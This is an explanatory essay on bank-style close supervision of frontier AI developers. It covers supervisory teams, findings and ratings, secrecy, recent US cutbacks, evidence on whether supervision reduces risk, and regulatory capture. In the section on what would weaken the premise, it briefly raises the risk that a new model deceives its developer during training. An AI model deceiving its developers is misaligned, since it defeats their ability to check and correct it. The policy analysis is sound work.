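# Close supervision of frontier AI developers and the risk of regulatory capture

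## What is close supervision, and why does the number of developers matter?

Close supervision is a way of regulating an industry in which officials follow individual companies continuously. They read internal documents, question staff and press managers to fix weaknesses before those weaknesses cause harm. Federal officials in the United States have examined banks since the 1860s, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at nuclear power plants. A number of scholars now want something similar for the companies that train the most capable AI models, and some of those companies have put forward versions of their own. By July 2026 the White House was reviewing a Treasury-backed plan for a dedicated regulator, according to Mark Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*. (FINRA is the industry-funded body that polices US securities brokers.)

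*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) defines frontier AI as general-purpose systems that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. A frontier developer is a company that trains such systems. Lawmakers need something easier to measure, so they usually identify these companies by the computing power used in training, by revenue, or by both.

Much of what outsiders know about frontier AI comes from self-reports, meaning the risk assessments, test results and incident notices that a developer produces about itself. Outsiders rely on them because the company knows far more about its own risks than any overseer does, a gap called information asymmetry. Close supervision is meant to narrow that gap. Its best-known danger is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees at the public's expense, whether through job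 prospects, social ties or dependence on the firms for information.

### Rules, supervision and enforcement

People often use "regulation" and "supervision" interchangeably. *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues, 2017), an inside account of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's work, distinguishes them. In its usage, regulation is writing rules. Supervision is monitoring particular firms for rule violations and for unsafe conduct the rules do not cover, and making sure the firms stop. Enforcement is using legal compulsion, such as a fine or a cease-and-desist order.

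A rule might require a bank to fund a minimum share of its lending with shareholders' money, so that shareholders bear losses first. Writing that minimum into law is rule-making. An examiner who reads the loan files, decides that the bank has lent too freely to property developers and tells its managers to tighten their lending standards is supervising, even if the bank meets the minimum. If the managers refuse and the agency issues an order, that is enforcement.

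Most supervisory activity never leads to a formal enforcement action. *Supervising Large Complex Financial Institutions* (Eisenbach, Hirtle and colleagues, 2016) counts about 1,340 ordinary supervisory findings (formal notices that a firm must fix a weakness), 160 urgent ones and about 20 formal enforcement actions for the largest institutions in the New York district between January 2011 and November 2014.

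*The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, by Peter Wills, gives the definition of supervision that fits AI best. It defines supervision as a power to gather information combined with discretion to act on it. Supervisors can get non-public information without a formal investigation by reviewing documents, sitting in on meetings, interviewing employees at any level and asking for more data. They also judge when and how to step in, and may offer informal advice, require a change of practice, delay a launch or escalate to penalties. Neither power is much use alone, because supervisors need non-public information to judge when to step in and the authority to act on what they find.

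Daniel Tarullo (2026) argues in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* that writing good rules and checking compliance is not enough for banks. An environmental agency can measure a plant's air emissions, but nobody can measure a bank's risk of failure. Banking rules therefore rely on proxies such as minimum capital, which a bank can satisfy while growing more dangerous. Outsiders cannot tell how carefully a bank made its loans, and its risks can build up fast. Examiners with inside access are meant to catch the problems that these proxies miss.

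This reasoning also applies to AI. Nobody can directly measure a model's chance of contributing to a catastrophe either, and training compute, the usual proxy, is arguably cruder than a capital ratio. Safety practice is also younger. Schuett and colleagues judged in 2024 that tests for dangerous capabilities had no established best practice, and that regulators would find it much easier to assess whether a company's safety measures were adequate than to specify the measures themselves. This favours supervision over detailed rules, at least for now, though they expect the balance to shift towards rules as safety practices become established.

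Supervisors who have discretion also need sanctions they can realistically use. Under the banking law of the 1860s, the Comptroller of the Currency could close a national bank that broke the statute, but had little else to threaten it with. Closing a bank often did more harm than the violation, so the Comptroller let violations pass. Congress added milder sanctions only later, with cease-and-desist orders in 1966 and civil fines in 1978, as Tarullo recounts. An AI supervisor whose only sanction was to ban a model would have the same problem. Wills therefore imagines supervisors with a range of powers. They would begin by spreading good safety practice from one developer to another, and could later delay deployments, require changes to a system or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

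The same discretion can produce arbitrary decisions, leave companies unsure how to comply and make the supervisor a target for hackers who want the companies' secrets. Wills's longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, therefore reserves supervision for cases where no other kind of regulation would work, where the goal matters more than the risks of giving officials so much discretion, and where supervision could actually achieve the goal. Frontier AI plausibly meets the first two conditions. Whether it meets the third is an empirical question, and Tarullo doubts that even bank supervision, in its present form, reliably meets it.

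### Why a small number of firms makes depth affordable

Supervisors of this kind have to learn each company separately. Knowing how JP Morgan approves a trade is of limited use at Wells Fargo, so the cost of supervision rises roughly with the number of firms. The cost is high. The economists Lucca and Townsend put the Federal Reserve's supervisory staff at about 4,500 in 2015, some 50% more than before the 2008 financial crisis and about a fifth of the Fed's workforce.

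A government will spend that much per firm only where a single failure could do great damage to people outside the firm, and it can keep spending only where there are few such firms. The Federal Reserve sorts banks by size. According to its *Supervisory Developments*, firms with less than $10 billion in assets fall into a programme for community banks, while the fullest programme covers only the largest firms. *Global Systemically Important Banks*, also from the Federal Reserve, lists eight companies in that programme as of February 2026. Nuclear power fits less well because the United States has 54 plants, but plants are more standardised than global banks, and an accident could clearly do great damage.

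Frontier AI looks closer to the banks. Dean Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, count five to ten firms in the United States. Other estimates range from three to six. Schuett and colleagues refer to a handful, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* adds Meta.

The estimates differ mostly because they use different criteria for which companies to count. The lowest counts include only the companies with the most advanced capabilities, where new catastrophic risks would first appear. A count based on spending also includes well-funded firms that are slightly behind. Thomas would cover any entity with a model trained on at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and wants the criteria to include start-ups too, so that they have a say in the rules.

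Banking had the same ambiguity. The programme that now covers eight companies covered sixteen in February 2016, according to the list that Eisenbach and colleagues reproduce. The same eight big American banks remain, but four foreign banks and four non-bank firms, three of them insurers, have dropped off. So a count of "the firms that matter" is partly a policy choice, and an AI supervisor's workload would depend on who made that choice.

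If each developer gets a dedicated team of 15 to 20 people, supervising five to ten developers would take 75 to 200 people. Thomas uses roughly $1 million a year as the benchmark pay for a strong AI engineer. At that rate, the teams would cost between $75 million and $200 million a year.

The New York Fed's experience suggests that a team of 15 to 20 is sensible, if slightly lean. Its teams for the largest firms in 2014 ranged from 8 to 21 people, with an average of 12, and specialists in particular risks added the equivalent of about 9 more per firm. Salaries for these teams would be only part of the cost. The New York Fed's supervision group had about 675 staff at the end of 2014, of whom the equivalent of about 240 worked on the largest firms. The others supervised smaller institutions, wrote policy or provided support. An AI supervisor would also need support staff, secure facilities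 and computing power for its own tests. If these tripled the cost, the range would become $225 million to $600 million.

Both figures are small compared with the industry's revenue. By the writer Benjamin Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion in annualised revenue by July 2026. The salary bill for supervising five to ten developers would be at most 0.2% of those two companies' revenue alone, and the tripled bill at most 0.6%. A fee on the companies could cover either amount with little noticeable effect.

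Finding the people is harder. An ordinary agency cannot pay $1 million, and Thomas thinks Congress will not let civil servants earn that much, which is one reason for preferring an industry-funded body. Wills hopes that public service and real decision-making power will make up part of the difference, and for some recruits they might. But an agency that pays much less may get fewer people than assumed, or people with less experience of frontier systems.

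### Attaching duties to the company

Counting firms makes sense only if the law applies to firms, and much AI legislation has set its scope by model instead. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and legislators later added a cost condition. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose entity-based regulation, in which a law applies to a company because of its characteristics and activities, and the duties cover the company's risky activities as a whole.

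Their case against model thresholds is partly technical. In September 2024, the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1, which "thinks" before it answers and performs better when it has more computing power to do so. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, yet almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. Training compute is also hard to count, because it is unclear whether the total should include computing power used to generate artificial training data or used in failed training runs. Developers would have a motive to choose whichever method kept them under the threshold.

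A threshold based directly on dangerous capabilities would be worse in one respect, because a developer could stay exempt from the law by not looking for them.

The other part of the case concerns risks that do not come from any one model. A foreign government might steal an algorithmic secret from a careless developer. An insider might sabotage the systems that keep a company's models in check, or managers might quietly abolish an internal safeguard. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks than drug makers. A pill that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous because of something the manufacturer does next, so it is reasonable to regulate the pill. A failure in a bank's processes, however, can turn a safe product into a risky one overnight.

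As an illustration, Ball and Ramakrishnan would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. At that threshold, a 15-to-20-person team would cost 1.5% to 2% of the smallest covered firm's research budget. A company might try to split its spending among subsidiaries, but courts and bank regulators can already treat connected companies as one, and so few companies spend this much that an attempt would be easy to spot. A legislature could adopt this threshold without adopting close supervision. It could impose anything from a light duty to disclose to rules as intensive as nuclear licensing, and Ball and Ramakrishnan do not choose between them.

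### What small numbers cost the supervisor

Having only a few frontier developers makes deep supervision affordable, but it also leaves the supervisor dependent on the firms it supervises. Bank examiners can compare large lenders' practices, and they have long experience of how banks fail. An AI supervisor would have only a handful of companies to compare, each using its own secret methods on systems that have existed for a few months. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that the public relies on the big developers to understand frontier risks, and they expect this to continue even with strong regulation and a much larger auditing industry. Schuett and colleagues want regulators to gain expertise from the companies through a collaborative relationship, but they warn in the same passage about capture.

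The labour market is just as narrow. Most of the researchers who could evaluate a frontier system work for the companies that build them, according to Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*. A supervisor would have to hire from those companies and would lose staff back to them. A bank examiner leaving government can choose among thousands of banks, law firms and consultancies, most of which the examiner has never dealt with. An AI examiner's best offers might all come from the five or ten companies the agency supervises. Wills regards undue deference to industry as a real drawback of supervision, especially where firms pay far more than the state. Higher government pay would help, but examiners would still have few other employers to choose from.

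Having only a few developers makes close supervision look easy to fund, but it also makes examiners dependent on those developers. Hiring more examiners would not remove this dependence, because they would rely on the same sources and have the same career prospects. Most of the evidence on how much bias such dependence causes comes from banking supervision.

### What would weaken the premise

This assumes that dangerous capabilities stay with a few companies within the supervisor's reach, and cheaper training would undermine that assumption. If 50 firms could build models worth supervising closely, teams of the same size would require 750 to 1,000 people in total and cost $750 million to $1 billion a year. The industry could still afford that, but it is much less clear that a government could find a thousand such examiners. It would probably have to supervise most of the firms more lightly,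 as the Federal Reserve does with small banks.

Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model. Once the files are public, a supervisor at the developer's office cannot control how people modify them. Thomas would put the burden on the US businesses that deploy such models, through a registry of tested versions. American examiners also have no access to foreign developers, such as Chinese companies. The government can bar US cloud providers from offering an uncertified foreign model, which would cover most business use, but a determined individual would still be able to get it.

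Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that rules for the largest developers would not be enough if models well behind the frontier could help people make biological weapons. They admit they have no very good answer to that problem beyond heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure. But they argue that the leading companies would still pose risks of their own, such as a new model that deceives its developer during training. That seems right, and it suggests that close supervision has most to offer in overseeing what the leading developers do before release, including how they train models, use them internally and guard their secrets. It can do far less about older capabilities once they have spread.

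## How does continuous supervision of a large bank work?

Continuous supervision means that a standing team follows one firm all year and receives a steady flow of its internal information. At smaller American banks, examiners still use the older method of a full examination, typically once a year, to judge the bank's condition at that moment. The best public account of continuous supervision comes from Eisenbach and colleagues, who interviewed the New York Fed's supervisors in 2014 and analysed records of how they spent their time. Some details have changed since then, but anyone designing close supervision for AI would probably start from the cycle described in that study.

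### The team and its plan

A senior supervisory officer heads the team that supervises a large New York bank and deals with its chief executive and directors. A deputy runs the team day to day and meets the executives one level down. Financial analysts follow the bank's earnings, capital and cash, and talk to its chief financial officer. Business specialists learn how each major division makes its money. Other members cover governance, including how the bank pays its staff and how it would wind itself down in a crisis. Specialists in particular risks, such as bad loans or faulty financial models, report both to the head of the team and to a separate department that studies the same risk across many banks.

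Under Fed policy, team members normally move to supervising another firm after at most five years, partly so that they do not adopt the bank's point of view. The heads of the teams for the largest firms had stayed an average of only 2.3 years since 2000. Such short stays help keep supervisors independent, but they must also limit how well supervisors know the bank. If a new head needs a year to understand a global bank, little more than a year remains to use that understanding.

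The supervisory year starts with an assessment of the bank's biggest risks, which the team turns into a written plan that the bank does not see. A committee of senior officials from across the Federal Reserve sets the final priorities and reviews them with the team twice a year. Teams usually have more to investigate than they have time for, and they try to leave some time free for surprises. About half of their work concerns a single firm, and the rest covers several firms at once.

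### Reports, meetings and examinations

Staff working on the largest firms spent about 60% of their hours in 2014 on routine monitoring and other everyday tasks. The team can request any report the bank produces and look at the bank's own reporting systems. Reports arrive daily, weekly, monthly or quarterly. Supervisors take a particular interest in papers written for the board and senior managers, because these show what the decision-makers knew. There is far too much material to study closely, so supervisors mostly look for changes, such as a new product or a jump in short-term borrowing.

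Meetings help supervisors interpret the reports. Some have a fixed agenda, and others let managers talk about whatever they think is important. A supervisor might ask, "How did you get comfortable with that decision?" Team members often ask several people the same question, because inconsistent answers can point to a problem.

When something looks wrong, the team can investigate informally, with extra meetings, data requests and some testing of individual transactions, or it can open a targeted examination. For example, if it opens an examination because it suspects that the bank has become careless about lending to property developers, it sends a letter announcing the examination and asking for documents, then writes a memo setting out its questions and methods. Examiners compare the loan files with the bank's own policies, regulatory standards or other banks' practices. They present their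 conclusions to the bank's managers at a closing meeting and follow up with a formal report. More senior officials review the work at each stage. This process takes time, and teams often prefer the informal route, which can lead to the same penalties.

A horizontal examination covers the same issue at several banks at once. The Fed runs large programmes of this kind every year on capital, access to cash, and plans for surviving or winding down after a disaster. The capital programme includes a stress test, which estimates how much each bank would lose in a severe hypothetical recession. The programme covered 31 firms at the time of the study. At that time, the Fed could object to a bank's capital plan and so restrict its dividends and share buybacks. Since 2020, the stress-test results have instead helped set each bank's capital requirement.

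These comparisons help supervisors tell one bank's bad habit from normal industry practice. An AI supervisor could likewise run the same dangerous-capability test at every frontier developer. But with so few developers, a mistake they all made would look like normal practice.

### Findings and ratings

When supervisors find a weakness that the bank must fix, they usually write to its board, describing the problem and setting a deadline. The bank draws up a plan, which the supervisors review. They later check whether the fix is likely to last, partly by using the work of the bank's internal auditors. Supervisors can start at any level of severity and escalate if the bank does too little.

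| Action | What it involves | Public? |
|---|---|---|
| Matter requiring attention | A weakness to fix within a reasonable period | No |
| Matter requiring immediate attention | An urgent, serious or repeated weakness | No |
| Memorandum of understanding | An agreement covering several weaknesses, often with restrictions until the bank fixes them | No |
| Written agreement, cease-and-desist order or fine | Formal action with legal force | Usually |

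Banks are slow to fix the problems that supervisors find. About half of the ordinary findings that the New York Fed issued to its largest firms between January 2011 and November 2014 were still open at the end of that period. The closed ones had taken an average of 1.4 years, and the open ones had already lasted an average of 1.7. Even the urgent findings that had closed took a year on average. Such delays may be tolerable for a bank's loan records, but a frontier developer can release several models in 18 months, so a finding about one model could easily be obsolete before anyone closed it. Findings about the company's processes, such as how it decides that a model is safe to use internally, would stay relevant longer.

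The team proposes a rating for the firm once a year. Senior officials consider the proposals for all the largest firms together, to keep the standards consistent. As Tarullo explains, individual banks get a score from 1 (best) to 5 under CAMELS, which stands for capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. The Fed uses a separate system for the large holding companies that own banks. A poorly rated bank may have to pay higher deposit insurance premiums and get official approval before changing its directors or senior managers. A commercial bank also needs an overall score of 1 or 2 to count as "well managed", a condition for sharing an owner with an investment bank, so good ratings matter a great deal to conglomerates such as JP Morgan Chase.

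### Why banks comply with requests that do not bind them

Most of what supervisors tell a bank has no legal force. Even a matter requiring attention rests on supervisory practice rather than a specific statutory power. Banks usually comply anyway, largely because supervisors have strong legal powers they could use if a bank refused.

The Bank Holding Company Act lets the Fed collect the information it needs. Under the Federal Deposit Insurance Act, regulators can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice, remove its officials, impose fines for each day misconduct continues and, in extreme cases, end its deposit insurance. They can also take formal action to limit a bank's growth or force it to sell assets. From 2018 until 2025, the Fed barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its 2017 size, after a scandal over accounts customers had never asked for.

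Supervisors also influence banks through their power to approve mergers and new branches. An agency can block a merger because it doubts the quality of the management. Mergers often have to happen quickly, and Tarullo suggests that banks may work much harder than usual to satisfy supervisors around the time of an application.

A frontier developer needs no charter or deposit insurance, and a supervisory rating would have no effect on it unless a legislature attached consequences to the rating. A supervisor's closest substitute for power over bank mergers would be power over the release or internal use of models, because delay would be expensive for the company.

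Some critics object to supervisors influencing banks through requests that aren't legally binding. American Action Forum's *Bank Supervision*, a think-tank analysis, describes matters requiring attention as "nonbinding but influential" and links them to examiner overreach and high compliance costs. The criticism has some merit, because a bank that wants to keep a good rating has little reason to fight a single request, even an unreasonable one. Examiners can also end up making policy privately, one bank at a time, where Congress expected public rule-making.

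### What secrecy buys and costs

The law keeps most of this exchange secret. Confidential supervisory information includes examination reports, correspondence, findings and ratings, and a bank generally needs permission to disclose it. Secrecy lets managers be frank with examiners. It also lets examiners criticise a bank without frightening depositors into withdrawing their money, which could cause a bank with a fixable weakness to fail.

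Secrecy leaves outsiders barely able to judge the supervisors. Economists at the New York Fed acknowledge on Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's research blog, that information about supervision is often limited, because supervisors rely on banks' private data and keep many of their own actions private. If examiners raise few problems at a bank, the public cannot tell whether the bank is sound or the examiners are lenient, which makes regulatory capture harder to detect.

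The rules also get in the way of ordinary business. *Monthly Deposits* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the difficulties they cause for banks, their technology partners and the agencies themselves. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, proposed in June 2026 to allow some disclosures without prior approval. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, proposed a similar change in August.

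The fear of a bank run mostly doesn't apply to AI developers, since they have no depositors. Protecting trade secrets and security matters more than it does for banks, because a detailed finding might explain how to defeat a model's safeguards or steal its trained parameters. An AI supervisor could publish the number, general subject and age of each company's open findings and keep the technical details private. Outsiders could then see whether problems were piling up at one company, which they cannot do for a bank.

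### Where examiners work

The OCC stations examiners inside the largest banks it supervises. The New York Fed used to do the same, and its teams for the biggest firms spent about 90% of their hours on site in the decade before 2014. By 2014 the share had dropped to about 55%, as the New York Fed moved the teams back to its own offices. Remote access to the banks' systems had improved, and managers wanted supervisors to talk more to one another and to be more independent of the banks.

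British supervisors work mainly from their own offices and visit firms when they need to. The European Central Bank uses joint teams of its own staff and officials from national regulators, normally led by someone from outside the supervised bank's home country. Separate teams carry out on-site inspections. A mixed team is harder for any one national industry to influence, and an inspector who has not spent years with a bank's managers may find it easier to criticise them. But the inspectors have to learn things about the bank that the joint team already knows.

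Supervisors don't have to do all their work in one place. *Regulators tighten handling of sensitive exam data* (Sanneh, July 2026) reports that US bank regulators will restrict how they send and store highly sensitive information, partly by reviewing it on site, and will tell banks within 72 hours if someone compromises the banks' data. Supervisors of AI developers would have even more reason to leave the most sensitive material where it is. They could examine model parameters and security systems on the developer's premises and do everything else from a government office, which would limit both the security risk and daily contact with company staff.

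### Do the reasons for supervising banks apply to AI?

Governments supervise banks closely because outsiders cannot see inside them, nobody can measure their risk of failure directly, and other people pay when they fail. These reasons apply to frontier AI to different degrees.

**Opacity.** A bank examiner can open loan files that investors never see. Frontier AI is more opaque, because the developers themselves do not fully understand what their models have learned. This opacity is a strong reason to want supervisors inside AI companies, but they would learn less about the product than bank examiners do, since even the company's own researchers cannot predict how a model will behave. Access would still help a great deal with things that people can read and check, such as test records, security controls and the arguments staff had before a release.

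One objection to supervising AI developers like banks is that AI safety has no settled measures comparable to capital ratios. The case for judgement over detailed rules only partly answers this, but banking's measures are also less reliable than this objection implies. Silicon Valley Bank and two other large banks that failed in 2023 appear to have complied with most of their requirements for much of the period before they collapsed. US regulators recently considered requiring examiners to quantify the likelihood of harm, but decided against it because the figures would rest on subjective assumptions and give a false sense of precision.

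Bank examiners agree that losing money counts as harm, and they have a long record of it to study, including the hundreds of American banks that failed after 2008. AI examiners would have no catastrophes to study, and they might disagree about whether a worrying test result mattered. A company could contest almost any finding, and an examiner who relied on the company's expertise might well give way.

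Tarullo also points out that Congress has never specified how safe supervisors should make banks. In the 1960s, when there were few detailed rules, supervisors effectively decided for society how much risk to accept in exchange for more lending. Capital rules now settle much of that question, at least in principle. The problem is greater for AI because no comparable rule limits how much catastrophic risk a frontier developer may run, so supervisors would have to decide that company by company, perhaps in private. This would give unelected officials a lot of power, which a legislature could reduce by stating, even roughly, what level of risk is unacceptable.

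A failing bank can bring down its creditors, start runs on similar banks or force a sale of assets that cuts the value of everyone else's. Its shareholders bear only part of the damage, so they have too little reason to prevent it. Deposit insurance makes this worse, because insured customers need not worry about how the bank uses their money. Frontier AI developers also put strangers at risk. If an AI system helped someone make a biological weapon, the damage could far exceed what the company could pay for. Of the reasons for supervising banks, this one applies best to AI developers. But the public already backs banks through deposit insurance and emergency loans, and supervision is part of that bargain. AI developers receive no such guarantee, so it is politically harder to demand close supervision of them, even though the argument from harm is just as good.

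### The American retreat of 2025 and 2026

While some AI researchers were recommending bank-style supervision, American bank regulators were cutting it back. The Wall Street Journal reported in October 2025 that the Federal Reserve planned to reduce its supervision staff by 30%. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, had finished reorganising the oversight unit by June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Fed Reshapes Bank Oversight Unit to Target Core Financial Risks* (2026). *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision* (Berry, 2026) reported that in October the Fed was regrouping supervision into five regions and planning to raise the size at which banks face tougher standards.

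The OCC and the FDIC have changed what examiners may formally criticise, under a rule proposed in October 2025 and in effect since 2 November 2026. According to the OCC's summary for banks, *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), examiners can issue a matter requiring attention for either an actual violation of banking law or a departure from generally accepted standards of prudence. The departure must have materially harmed the bank's finances, or be reasonably expected to do so or to cause a material loss to the deposit insurance fund. The standard is higher for enforcement action against an "unsafe or unsound practice", where future harm must be likely. The Fed did not join the rule but adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to the law firm Crowell's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026).

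Suppose a bank keeps poor records of who approved its loans. An examiner who cannot connect this weakness to a material financial risk or a breach of the law may now offer only a "supervisory observation". The bank need not respond or tell its board. Examiners are not allowed to track whether the bank changes anything, or to escalate the observation merely because the bank has ignored it for years. They can still use the underlying facts to support a rating, which leaves them some informal influence.

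The agencies set out the arguments in the Federal Register (2026). Supporters say that many findings concern paperwork and other non-financial matters, and that bank staff spend more and more time responding to them. The OCC expects the change to save banks more than $100 million a year. FDIC chairman Travis Hill says the aim is to focus oversight, not water it down (Law360, *FDIC's Hill Says Supervision Rule Won't Tie Examiner Hands*). Opponents reply that weak procedures can be an early sign of financial trouble, and that waiting until harm is likely often means waiting too long. The agencies say their experience does not support the claim about procedures. The OCC accepts that the narrower standard could delay the discovery of risks, though it thinks this unlikely. Sanneh (2026), in *Safety and soundness rule puts nonmaterial risk onus on banks*, describes the result as shifting responsibility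 to the banks.

This threshold would be a poor model for AI, whatever its merits for banks. Nearly everything an examiner could find at a frontier developer before a catastrophe would be a weakness in procedure, such as a skipped test or a badly guarded server. Many of the worst outcomes are also unlikely in any given year, and opponents of the bank rule complained that a "likely" standard would leave out this kind of risk. An AI rule would have to count harm to the public, since a developer could endanger other people and remain very profitable.

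Regulators made the cutbacks by changing their own standards, which did not require a new Act of Congress. The Fed did so without even issuing a binding rule. Tarullo expects supervision to fail when an agency's leaders take a light-touch approach or drastically cut its resources, although he thinks it is prone to serious failures under more committed leaders too. An AI supervisor would be exposed to the same swings in policy. Congress could limit them by writing minimum staffing, a schedule of examinations and a definition of serious risk into the law that created the agency, but this would make the supervisor slower to adapt as the technology changed.

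## Does close supervision make firms safer?

Examiners go most often to banks that are already in trouble, so simply comparing closely supervised banks with lightly supervised ones would misleadingly suggest that supervision is dangerous. Correia, Luck and Verner (2025), in *Supervising Failing Banks*, calculate that American banks in their last year before failure had gone an average of 177 days since their previous examination, against 415 for banks in general. Economists have therefore looked for cases where supervision changed for reasons unrelated to the bank's health.

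### When supervision changes by accident

In the 1980s the regional office that oversaw savings institutions (lenders that specialised in home loans) across several southern states moved from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas. According to Bank Director's *When All the Examiners Left*, 37 of the 48 people in the supervision department quit rather than move, leaving two field agents to supervise almost 500 institutions. In 1986 the national regulator sent in 250 staff from elsewhere for six weeks of intensive examinations.

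Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, used this episode to measure the effect of losing examiners. The institutions that lost them made riskier loans, grew faster and relied more on low-quality capital than institutions in other districts under identical rules. They were also more likely to fail, and their failures cost more, partly because regulators took longer to close insolvent ones. Kandrac and Schlusche report in an earlier version of the paper that the extra risk-taking stopped after outside examiners arrived. They also found no such pattern at similar lenders in the area that had a different supervisor. This is strong evidence that ordinary supervision is better than almost none, but much weaker evidence on whether a bank with a normal team would be safer with a bigger one.

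*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) compares similar US banks that received different amounts of supervision. The Federal Reserve divides the country into 12 districts, and its examiners spend extra hours on the largest banks in each, even after allowing for size, complexity and rating. A bank can be among the largest in one district but not in another, so similar banks can get different amounts of attention because of where they are. When the paper matched such banks, the top-ranked ones had 15–25% lower ratios of non-performing loans, on which borrowers have stopped paying as agreed. It estimates that a 20% increase in supervisory hours is associated with 9–10% less volatile earnings, which protects a bank about as well as 1.5 to 2 percentage points of extra capital. The closely supervised banks were no less profitable and did not grow significantly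 more slowly. The benefits were larger in downturns.

Hirtle and colleagues could not fully rule out that being the biggest bank in a district might bring other advantages, such as weaker competition. They also cannot say which of the examiners' activities helped.

How strict supervisors are matters, as well as how many hours they spend. Many small American banks alternate between federal and state examiners, and the federal ones tend to give the same bank worse ratings. Correia and colleagues compared banks that happened to be due for a federal examination soon after Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008 with similar banks that were not. The banks due for a federal examination admitted more losses and paid out less in dividends. They were also 3.2 percentage points more likely to fail, in a sample where 3.4% of banks failed.

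Stricter bank supervision led to more failures, but mostly of banks that a lenient supervisor would have left open with losses on their books. Stricter supervisors closed failing banks about a year sooner, and those failures cost the deposit insurance fund around 9% less relative to the banks' assets. So supervision can protect the public by making a firm's failure more likely. Stricter supervision also reduced lending, including in categories of loan that had held up fairly well.

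Stricter supervision can also increase lending. In *The Death of a Regulator* (2024), Granja and Leuz studied the closure of the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had overseen about a tenth of American deposit-taking institutions. Its banks passed to stricter supervisors and then increased their lending to small businesses by roughly 10%. The increase came mainly from well-capitalised banks, especially those that changed how they were managed. Strict supervision can improve lending by healthy but badly run banks, although it seems to reduce lending during a crisis.

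Studies of on-site inspections in Europe also suggest that close supervision makes banks safer. Correia and colleagues cite work by Bonfim and co-authors on Portugal, where inspections made banks less inclined to refinance "zombie" firms that could not otherwise survive. They also cite Passalacqua and co-authors on Italy, where banks became more likely to reclassify loans as non-performing after unexpected inspections. Shareholders may benefit from supervision too. *The Value of Regulators as Monitors* finds that small bank holding companies lost a lot of market value when the Federal Reserve unexpectedly cut the reports it required from them.

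### What examiners learn that outsiders don't

Banks publish accounts every quarter and have considerable discretion over when to admit that a loan has gone bad. Correia and colleagues found that banks often corrected accounts they had already filed just after an examination. After an examination, a bank in its last year before failure had a 30% chance of revising its capital downwards and a 2% chance of revising it upwards. Failing banks' capital fell by about 9 percentage points of assets over their last five years, and about 4 of those points appeared only in revised accounts. Some of these corrections would have come anyway, but federal examiners prompted more of them than state examiners did on the same rotating schedule, so the examinations must have caused at least some.

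Examiners' ratings also predict bank failure well, but only over short periods. A bank with the worst rating had a 30% chance of failing within three years, while a bank with either of the two best ratings had almost none. Their short-term accuracy comes partly from supervisors themselves deciding when to close most failing banks. Over longer periods, simple measures of a bank's financial performance predicted failure better than the confidential ratings.

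Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Bank Supervision as Information Production*, tried to isolate what examiners add. They predicted the ratings from 25,245 Federal Reserve examinations of 2,593 bank holding companies between 2005 and 2023, using each company's accounts, its previous rating and, where available, its share price. The predictions explained 70–80% of the variation in ratings. An outsider could not predict ratings quite as well, because the previous rating is secret.

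The difference between a bank's actual and predicted ratings reflects examiners' private information, judgement and mistakes. The two ratings differed by 0.22 of a grade on average, on a five-grade scale. The gap was slightly larger (by 0.027 of a grade) when examiners visited in person, and slightly smaller (by 0.033) when their office was over 50 miles away. In-person visits made a difference mainly at privately held banks, where outsiders have no share price or stock analysts to learn from. They mattered very little at publicly traded banks.

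A rating one grade tougher than predicted led banks to shrink their assets by 5.9% and raise their capital ratios by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points. Beyhaghi and colleagues take this as a sign that examiners had real information about the banks, because the effect remains after accounting for each examiner's habitual toughness. But a harsh rating would make most banks cautious even if it were undeserved, so their reaction is better evidence that examiners have influence than that they are accurate.

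Some bank examiners are habitually much tougher than others. If an examiner has been one grade harsher than predicted at other banks, the next bank can expect a rating about a quarter of a grade harsher. Ratings were most lenient during the 2008 financial crisis, when they were 0.28 of a grade more lenient than predicted. They were strictest in 2014, after Congress had tightened the law, and became lenient again in the years before the bank failures of 2023. Supervisors seem to be toughest just after a disaster, when banks have already become more careful.

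### Why the evidence is hard to check

Most of these studies depend on confidential ratings or records of examiners' hours, so outside researchers cannot repeat them. Tarullo points out that most of their authors work for, or have ties to, the agencies they are assessing. Granja and Leuz, who are university academics, are an exception. The affiliated authors have published many unflattering results, including the leniency in booms and the weak long-range predictions, so deliberate bias is less of a worry, but outsiders cannot tell what they decided not to study.

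Bank failures also give a one-sided picture, because investigators publish detailed reports on banks that collapse but not on banks that examiners saved from collapse. The studies partly correct for this by comparing large groups of banks, so they measure average effects. Large banks fail so rarely that Hirtle and colleagues had to use signs of risk, such as bad loans, instead of failures. The experiment on strictness left out every bank with more than $10 billion in assets.

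The effect of supervision on rare disasters is even harder to measure. Suppose five firms each had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and close supervision halved that chance. Over ten years the expected number of catastrophes would fall from 0.5 to 0.25, an enormous benefit that no statistical study of those five firms could detect.

### Tarullo's case that supervision will keep failing

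Tarullo led the Federal Reserve's work on bank supervision as a governor after the 2008 crisis, so he is not a natural opponent of it. But he expects serious failures even under leaders who want supervision to be strict, for several reasons.

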